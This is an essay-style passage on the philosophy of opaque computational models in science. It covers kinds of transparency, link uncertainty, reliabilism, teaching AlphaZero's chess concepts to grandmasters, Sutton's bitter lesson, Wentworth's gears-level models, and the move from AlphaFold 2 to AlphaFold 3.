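Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computer simulation, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know every element of it that matters for judging its results. He argued in 2004 that where scientists can't remove the opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks this gives up too early, because a system can be opaque in one respect and transparent in another. She separates three kinds of transparency:

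- *Functional*: people know which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models can lack this even though people wrote every line. Programmers join the parts for oceans, clouds and ice with *kludges*, patches that make the program work but have no scientific rationale.
- *Structural*: people know how the code carries out the algorithm. When cosmologists compared two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, they found coding errors that their field had missed.
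- *Run*: people know what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

In a small neural network, a researcher can trace every neuron's response to a picture and still not know why the network labels it a dog. Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. The training procedure doesn't have this problem, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often program it themselves.

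A climate model can combine well-understood physics with patches that nobody can justify, so there is no sharp line between understood and opaque systems. Creel's best argument for transparency is that scientists often have no other way to check a computation. The cosmologists did have another way, because they could compare two programs meant to calculate the same thing. Comparison is a weaker check for neural networks trained on the same data, since they may all learn the same mistake, as the pneumonia models probably did with asthma.

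### Whether the obstacle is opacity or missing evidence

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding. Her central example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a board with two kinds of coin that stand for people of different races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated even though a coin can stay where it is outnumbered, such as when five of its eight neighbors are of the other kind.

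The model is completely transparent, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that people move for the reason the model assumes, and they found only limited evidence, many years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, and the stork regression has the same problem.

Sullivan also argues that people can often ignore how a model works inside. Schelling's result is the same on a computer as with coins on a checkerboard. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which of two methods a program uses to compute factorials (products such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), as long as the answers are right. She therefore expects a neural network to provide understanding to the extent that evidence links it to the phenomenon it models. Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia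 from medical records, does poorly by this standard. A network that recognizes skin cancer does better, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that the comparison with factorials fails. Everyone knows what a factorial program should compute, because a single line of text defines it for every input. Nobody can write such a line for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if each picture has only 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible pictures, and people have labeled only some tens of thousands. Schelling also chose his rules and could reason about them, while a network acquires its rules in training. Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque models can give understanding in a weak sense, for example by suggesting possible causes. But they argue that people need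 to understand the models better to use them to explain why something happens. In the later *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart examines what conditions a network would have to meet to provide this explanatory understanding.

Sullivan is right that transparency is not enough, but link uncertainty and opacity are harder to separate than she suggests. To show that the causes in a model match those in the world, researchers must first know which causes the model contains. They can find them in the rules of Schelling's board, but Vafa and colleagues had to run new experiments to test for them in the orbit network. For a neural network, reducing link uncertainty will often require reducing opacity too.

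Sullivan gives opacity a larger role in her later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*. She argues that as *inductive risk* (the risk of harm from accepting a wrong conclusion) grows, researchers need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency within it. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with simple models like Schelling's and treats machine learning models as *phenomenological models*, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it. On this view, a network is more like Kepler's ellipses than Newton's law. Such a model can still lead to understanding, as Kepler's ellipses helped Newton, but only if someone does further work.

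Some neuroscientists worry that modeling the brain with neural networks only replaces one black box with another. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that there is no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. One reason for optimism is that researchers can record or switch off any unit in an artificial network, which they can't do in a living brain.

### Relying on a model without seeing through it

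Opacity may matter less if scientists use a network only to get ideas. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Eamon Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when people treat a network's output as a finding that needs justification, or base an important decision on it. Philosophers of science have long separated the *context of discovery*, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which others test it. For example, a chemist who gets an idea from a dream can support it with an experiment without explaining how the dream arose.

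The AI-guided search for rare heat waves followed this pattern, as did Lemos and colleagues' recovery of the law of gravitation, because researchers could check both results without relying on the AI. Experiments on opaque models also led to the hypothesis about the predictability of large-scale weather. That hypothesis still needs testing, as does the half-open shape that Boltz-2 generated for the protein EF-Tu.

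Duede's defense works less well when a network discards data before scientists see it. Creel describes a proposal to use deep learning at the Large Hadron Collider, where computers keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If the network discards the first signs of an unknown particle, physicists have nothing left to test. They could reduce this risk by also saving a random sample, but it would probably miss very rare events.

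Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that scientists can be justified in believing a result even when they can't see through the process that produced it. Their *computational reliabilism* adapts an older theory of knowledge, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how the retina works. For computer simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

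1. verifying that the program solves its equations correctly and validating its results against observations
2. checking that the results hold up when the model's assumptions change
3. the past successes and failures of similar simulations
4. the knowledge of the experts who build and use them

This reliabilist argument is close to London's argument about drugs with unknown mechanisms. The usual objection is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions, and a good record may not cover the conditions that matter, as happened with the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones. Checking a model under changed assumptions can help, but only for changes that someone has thought of. Reliabilism also addresses only whether to believe a result, and a forecaster can be justified in expecting a storm tomorrow without knowing why it will form.

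Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as safety or fairness, which they can often achieve in other ways. For instance, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its decisions across groups of applicants without examining how the model works. The asthma case is a good reply to this, because nobody had known to test for that pattern. Krishnan's argument is also weak when understanding is itself the goal, as it often is in science.

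### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best test of whether people can learn from an opaque system comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search program explores possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many human chess concepts in the network, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

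They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, for adding up the network's internal numbers, z. The method had four steps:

1. *Choose positions.* They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that the program had learned late in training.
2. *Find candidate concepts.* For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. A program looked for weights, most of them zero, that gave the preferred continuation the higher total at every step, so that v · z(preferred) > v · z(worse). For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
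3. *Check that the concept is teachable.* They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and tested it on others. This version had agreed with the final one on the best move less than 20% of the time. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. *Check that it is new.* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

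Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both checks. The last step is only a rough test of novelty, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play might also pass.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles, then took part in a teaching experiment. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

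| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, since the published counts imply at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be real, but much less certain.

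A bigger problem is that no comparison group of grandmasters trained on random positions, as the early version of AlphaZero also had. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a black pawn to advance to h6, then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White then has the better position, but would be lost if the black pawn were not on h6. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four,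 and called the idea in a related puzzle "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

If the gains are real, the grandmasters acquired part of what De Regt requires. They could sometimes foresee where AlphaZero's ideas would lead, but neither they nor the researchers could state a theory, and the network remained opaque. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests why stating such a theory may be hard. In a different chess network of grandmaster strength, the early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

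Chess is also an easy case by Sullivan's standard. The rules define the whole game, so a strong player can check a new idea by working through the moves. A concept taken from a network that predicts protein structures might describe real chemistry or only a quirk of the training data, and biologists would need experiments to tell which.

### Believing that one understands

The grandmasters had to solve new puzzles, so the experiment didn't depend on their own impression of what they had learned. Scientists who use AI tools often have no such test. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a future in which "we produce more but understand less". They consider tools that summarize the literature, stand in for human participants, analyze large datasets or judge papers, and describe three illusions that such tools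 could encourage:

- *Explanatory depth*: scientists believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for example because a model predicts it well.
- *Exploratory breadth*: they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- *Objectivity*: they believe a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

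Some of their evidence comes from psychology experiments. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had learned nothing about how it works. Others mistook what they could find on the internet for their own knowledge, and students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with AI help. These results make the first illusion plausible, but they mostly concern the public and students. Scientists may be better at noticing gaps in their understanding of their own field, or worse because they are more confident.

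Later evidence fits parts of the warning. The orbit network shows how accurate predictions could mislead a scientist into thinking a model had found the underlying law. The concern behind STOC's new rules supports the claim that scientists may produce more and understand less, but it doesn't show that authors overestimate their own understanding. Specialists' use of AI to study the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against the warning, because gaps in their understanding would have been hard to hide in whiteboard talks.

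The second illusion concerns whole fields. Messeri and Crockett compare the danger to a monoculture, a single crop that is efficient to grow but vulnerable to one disease. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on questionnaires and less on observing behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Climate science has a similar risk with the AIMIP models. If researchers used only models trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, they could easily mistake the models' agreement for confirmation.

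## Whether understood methods gain value over time

Scientists who produce more and understand less may be making a sensible short-term choice, because working out a mechanism usually takes longer than finding something that works. John Wentworth (2019) argues in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* that the extra work is worthwhile if people can reuse the result often enough. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) draws almost the opposite lesson from the history of AI, arguing that methods built on human knowledge do well at first, but general methods that exploit growing computing power later outperform them.

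### Understanding as a capital investment

Wentworth's first example is a maze. The usual way to solve one is to try a path and turn back at dead ends. Another way is to look for a chain of walls that crosses the whole maze and has only one opening. Any route between points on opposite sides of the chain must pass through that opening, and the shortest route between points on the same side never does. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth finding for a single route. But the chain doesn't depend on where a route starts or ends, so someone who needs many routes through the same maze can use it for all of them.

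Wentworth calls a model of a system's internal parts a *gears-level model* and distinguishes it from other models by the range of questions it can answer. Suppose a crank on one side of a closed gearbox turns a wheel on the other. A program fitted to measurements may predict the wheel's motion perfectly, whether the box contains three gears or five. A gears-level model also predicts what people will find when they open the box, so it can be wrong about the inside even if it is right about every turn of the wheel. It can also predict what will happen in situations for which nobody has data, such as someone hitting one half of the box with a hammer. By this definition, the stork regression has no gears even though it is readable, so Wentworth's argument is about knowing how the modeled system works.

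He claims that such knowledge lasts, while the results of trial and error lose value as conditions change. In an experiment he describes, groups of people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They often found the best settings but hardly improved at predicting how other settings would perform. With a different ramp or weights, they might have had to start again, while someone who had worked out the physics could have reused the same equations.

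In almost a century of data, the economist Bill Phillips found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This pattern broke down in the 1970s. After central banks had pursued more inflation, both were high for several years, so a government could not rely on the pattern to keep unemployment low by printing money. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted that the pattern would fail once people came to expect inflation. They could predict this because their models represented individual people's expectations and decisions, which the statistical pattern left out.

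Wentworth also gives an example that limits his claim. Without knowing the chemistry, Indigenous South Americans developed slow processing steps that remove the cyanide from manioc, a root crop. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without these steps, and people who ate too much of it over many years became ill. The recipe kept its value for centuries because the plant's chemistry stayed the same, so knowledge from trial and error loses value only as fast as conditions change. Still, people who know about the cyanide can do more, such as test a new recipe or breed safer plants.

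### When the investment pays

Suppose finding a mechanism takes 1,000 hours and each later problem then takes 2 hours, compared with 12 hours by trial and error. After n problems, the totals are 1,000 + 2n and 12n, so understanding pays after

1,000 / (12 − 2) = 100 problems

A start-up that will run out of money after 50 problems should use trial and error, which takes 600 hours instead of 1,100. A profession that shares its findings might meet 100 such problems in a week.

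Better general tools can increase the number of problems a team must solve before understanding the mechanism saves time overall. If they reduce trial and error from 12 hours per problem to 4, that number is 500. If the tools arrive unexpectedly after the first 50 problems, it is 300, so a team that had already found the mechanism and planned for 200 problems will lose 200 hours instead of saving 1,000. But better tools can also make mechanisms easier to find. If the search takes 200 hours instead of 1,000, understanding again saves time overall after 100 problems, even with trial and error at 4 hours. The neural network that helped recover the law of gravitation from planetary orbits was such a tool.

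Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that general heuristics are capital too. A person who learns to train neural networks can apply that skill to medical images, speech and much else, so opaque methods may transfer poorly within a field but well between fields. Wentworth accepts that the skill is an investment but replies that each trained model usually isn't, because a new problem requires a new model. That reply is weaker now that people reuse one large network for many tasks.

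According to the same discussion, hybrid methods keep both approaches competitive. Engineers can study an evolutionary program's solution to work out why it succeeds. They can also start from a design they understand and let an optimizer improve it, as computer chip designers do. In such cases, trial and error adds to understanding, which in turn speeds up trial and error, so comparing the resources each needs separately is misleading.

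An entrepreneur who posts as mr-hire argues in *When Gears Go Wrong* that people should seek this depth only in their own field and on their most important problems. Elsewhere, he says, learning only what goes into a model and what comes out gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort. In the example above, the first 200 hours of learning would save 8 hours per problem and be recovered after 25 problems. The remaining 800 hours would save only 2 more hours per problem and take 400 problems to recover. The percentages are a rule of thumb, not measurements, and the missing 20% of the benefit may include the unfamiliar cases in which understanding a mechanism is most useful. He also advises finding an expert when a problem needs one, which works only if someone else has learned the subject in depth.

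### The bitter lesson

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve a program. But much more computing power soon becomes available, and the methods that can use it are *search*, which explores many possible moves or solutions, and *learning*. He gives four cases:

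- *Chess*: In 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.
- *Go*: The same thing happened about 20 years later, when programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves overtook those designed around human knowledge.
- *Speech*: In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods based on *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. Neural networks with even less built-in knowledge have since done much better.
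- *Vision*: Early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn what to look for replaced them.

These cases are evidence against building human knowledge of a subject into a program, which is different from understanding how the program works. Deep Blue's designers knew how its search worked, and the mathematics behind hidden Markov models is known. Both were understood systems that beat other understood systems. Opaque systems won in Go and in the later stages of speech recognition and computer vision.

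The evidence on speech recognition is also thin, since Sutton covers its history in one paragraph and gives no error rates. In slides on the bitter lesson, Anna Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's well-known joke that his recognizer improved whenever he fired a linguist. The joke shows what one leading researcher thought of built-in linguistics but doesn't measure how much the linguistics contributed.

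### Which hand-built parts survived

In a reply to Sutton, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as search. It examined about 200 million positions per second and evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature gave a rook on a column blocked by a pawn about half the usual credit if the pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Three of the designers said this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. AlphaZero later needed none of the 8,000 features, so the knowledge in them was useful for about two decades and then became unnecessary.

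Later chess programs brought back an older method, conventional search. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how the developers of Stockfish, a conventional search program, borrowed techniques from Leela, a network that had learned chess by playing. They trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the best version of Leela and added it to Stockfish, which then beat Leela because its efficient search could look further ahead. This is evidence that a larger network doesn't always win, but it is weaker evidence against Sutton's argument, because search is one of the two methods he recommends.

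In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that in computer vision, people had only moved their knowledge to another part of the system. The most successful image networks of the time used *convolution*, which applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture. Designers chose it because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and Brooks expects that a network would need far more computation to learn this from examples. People also choose the training images and write the labels. Brooks concludes that a fair comparison has to include all the human work and computing power a method needs.

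Nielsen also objects that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win without saying when. An engineer who needs a chess program or a forecast within five years can't tell from this which method to choose. Sutton leaves out problems on which better understanding has helped more than added computing power. One of Nielsen's examples is splitting a whole number into its prime factors. The simplest method tries every divisor up to the number's square root. If computers double in speed every two years, they become about 34 million times faster in fifty years, but this adds only about 15 digits to the numbers they can factor this way. With better algorithms, people have factored numbers of 250 digits. The result on the 3SUM problem shows that an opaque system can now find new algorithms too, though people can understand the algorithm it found.

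### What Sutton has said since

Large language models are a hard case for the bitter lesson because they depend on huge amounts of both computation and human writing. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton says he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace language models, which would be another instance of the lesson. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example. They improved greatly through computation, but he thinks the finite supply of human text will hold them back.

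This makes the lesson difficult to test on language models, because it is confirmed both if they keep improving, which shows that computation wins, and if something overtakes them, which shows that human knowledge is a dead end. Patel thinks language models could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replies that people could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge and fell behind. Language models have since found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, so learning from human text did not limit them to what people already knew. Sutton considers mathematics a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to act in the physical world to learn about it.

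Rogers instead argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that where human knowledge is itself the subject, better models will always need better human contributions. A chess program can produce unlimited games by playing itself, but somebody has to write the texts that a language model learns from. Using text written by another model doesn't remove this dependence, because that model also learned from people.

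Sutton's recent position is also milder than the one many people use his essay to support. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and have become enemies only in practice, a point he had already made in 2019. He also says AI needs sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation. Both statements are consistent with Wentworth's claim that understanding can be a good investment.

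### Fifty years of weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a useful test of both arguments, because meteorologists have been improving models based on the same physics for over half a century. Messori and colleagues put the gain at roughly one day of useful lead time per decade, or about five days in total. Better physics, observations, data assimilation and computers all contributed, so the record doesn't show how much of the gain came from understanding. But it does show that researchers can improve an understood method in many ways without starting again. Physics-based forecasting also fits part of Sutton's argument, since faster computers allow finer grids.

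Within a few years of 2022, AI models matched or beat physics-based models on most average scores, even though physics-based models had half a century of accumulated improvements. GraphCast outperformed HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, where a target is, for example, the temperature at one height and one lead time. GenCast outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

However, the AI models partly depended on the older physics-based work, because they learned from weather records that a physics-based model had helped to reconstruct. Wentworth's essay describes how people benefit from reusing their own understanding, but in weather forecasting some of the benefit went to developers of a rival method. The AI models therefore caught up faster than learning alone would have allowed.

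### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

In protein structure prediction, knowing the physics did not give scientists a practical method for most proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two older approaches. One simulates the forces between atoms, which takes too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins and is hard to make accurate enough. In the break-even example, this would be like finding the mechanism but then needing 20 hours per problem instead of 2, so trial and error, at 12 hours per problem, would remain faster however many problems there are. The other approach uses evolution. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across related species, the amino acids there probably touch.

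DeepMind's first AlphaFold won a blind protein structure prediction contest in 2018. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, its network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate program then searched for a structure that fit them. AlphaFold 2, a completely different design, won in 2020 with a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

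AlphaFold 2 is opaque, but its designers built a lot of knowledge into it. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C can be at most 9 apart. The network therefore updates its information about each pair using triangles of amino acids. Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, so one part of the network guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output the same way. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* traces this part to the symmetry principles of physics.

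In 2024 Abramson, Adler and colleagues, in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed much of this:

| Knowledge built into AlphaFold 2 | What happened in AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Sequences of related proteins, used in all 48 main blocks | Reduced to 4 simpler blocks |
| Triangles of amino acids | Kept |
| Each amino acid's backbone as a rigid piece, with angles for its side chain | Dropped |
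| Guaranteed response to rotation | Dropped |
| Training penalties for chemically impossible structures | Dropped |

AlphaFold 3 replaces the rigid pieces with *diffusion*, a general method also common in image generators. During training, a program moves atoms at random and the network learns to put them back. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and repeatedly corrects them. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures more accurately than its predecessor and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, for which the rigid pieces were awkward.

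*How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* notes that the final stage of AlphaFold 3, which produces the coordinates, drops almost everything people had believed made AlphaFold 2 successful. That supports Sutton's argument, but only for this stage. The triangle updates remain, as *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition* also describes. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in physics and geometry with letting AlphaFold 2 learn efficiently from limited data, and such knowledge may be most valuable where new data are hard to obtain. By 2021, experiments had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, and each structure can take months or years to determine.

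Dropping the knowledge also led to errors. On one benchmark, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had a part with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the input included the correct form. Some predictions had overlapping atoms. Abramson and colleagues reduced these errors by penalizing them when choosing among several predictions, which put some chemical knowledge back in at a later step. AlphaFold 3 also failed many of the tests with altered binding sites.

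### Pretrained models as capital

A *pretrained model* is a network trained on a large, general collection of data so that others can use or adapt it for many tasks. Like a gears-level model, it takes a lot of work to build and then makes later problems easier, but nobody has to understand it. If training takes the equivalent of 10,000 hours of work and the model reduces each problem from 12 hours to 4, it will have saved as much work as it took to train after 1,250 problems. A company with millions of users can reach that number almost immediately.

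The investment may not last long, because developers replace these models often. TabPFN-3 and its more accurate successor, TabPFN-3.5, both appeared in 2026. The old model loses value because a better one is available, but it still works as well as before on the same data, unlike an advertisement that stops working when the audience changes. Newton's law of gravitation has lost far less value this way, since engineers still use it long after physicists found a more accurate theory.

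Sutton objects to how much developers discard. A language model's weights stop changing once it is in use, and he criticizes the huge cost of training each new model from the internet. He expects people will eventually copy a system that has already learned and let the copy keep learning.

Opaque methods can also gain value over time, because one model's outputs can help train the next even if nobody understands how the models work. Jumper and colleagues used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, then trained the final version partly on the most confident predictions. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed structure. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by training it on predictions from an older AlphaFold model, which usually represented these parts as long, loose loops. However,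 training on another model's outputs can also copy its mistakes.

### Which findings outlast a model

Research on how an opaque model works has little lasting value if its findings don't apply to later models. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 suggest that some findings do. Before building AlphaFold 3, its designers had removed most of the complex components in AlphaFold 2's final stage and found that accuracy fell only modestly, which helped lead them to AlphaFold 3's simpler design. They did this without working out what the network had learned.

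Two weaknesses also carried over from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and AlphaFold 3 still does worse on proteins with few relatives. Both versions usually predict a single shape, even for proteins that change shape. For example, AlphaFold 3 predicts a closed shape for the protein cereblon with or without a drug attached, although the protein is open without the drug. Other findings did not carry over. Biologists could recognize the parts of a protein without a fixed structure by their ribbon-like appearance in AlphaFold 2's predictions, but AlphaFold 3's designers had to train it to produce a similar appearance.

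The weaknesses that persisted probably come from the data, since both networks learned mainly from static structures and both use related sequences. The finding about ribbons depended on how one network generated its output. If this pattern holds for other models, studying what a model's training data can teach it will have more lasting value than studying one design. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, built by overlapping teams.

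For language models, the evidence is even more limited. Researchers used a sparse model's circuit to predict an error on long lists, and the same error appeared in ordinary models, so that finding applied beyond one network. But small transformers that differed only in their random seed could follow different bracket rules, and a new model generally needs a new sparse autoencoder. Findings that apply to only one network have to save as much time as they took to produce before the next version replaces that network.
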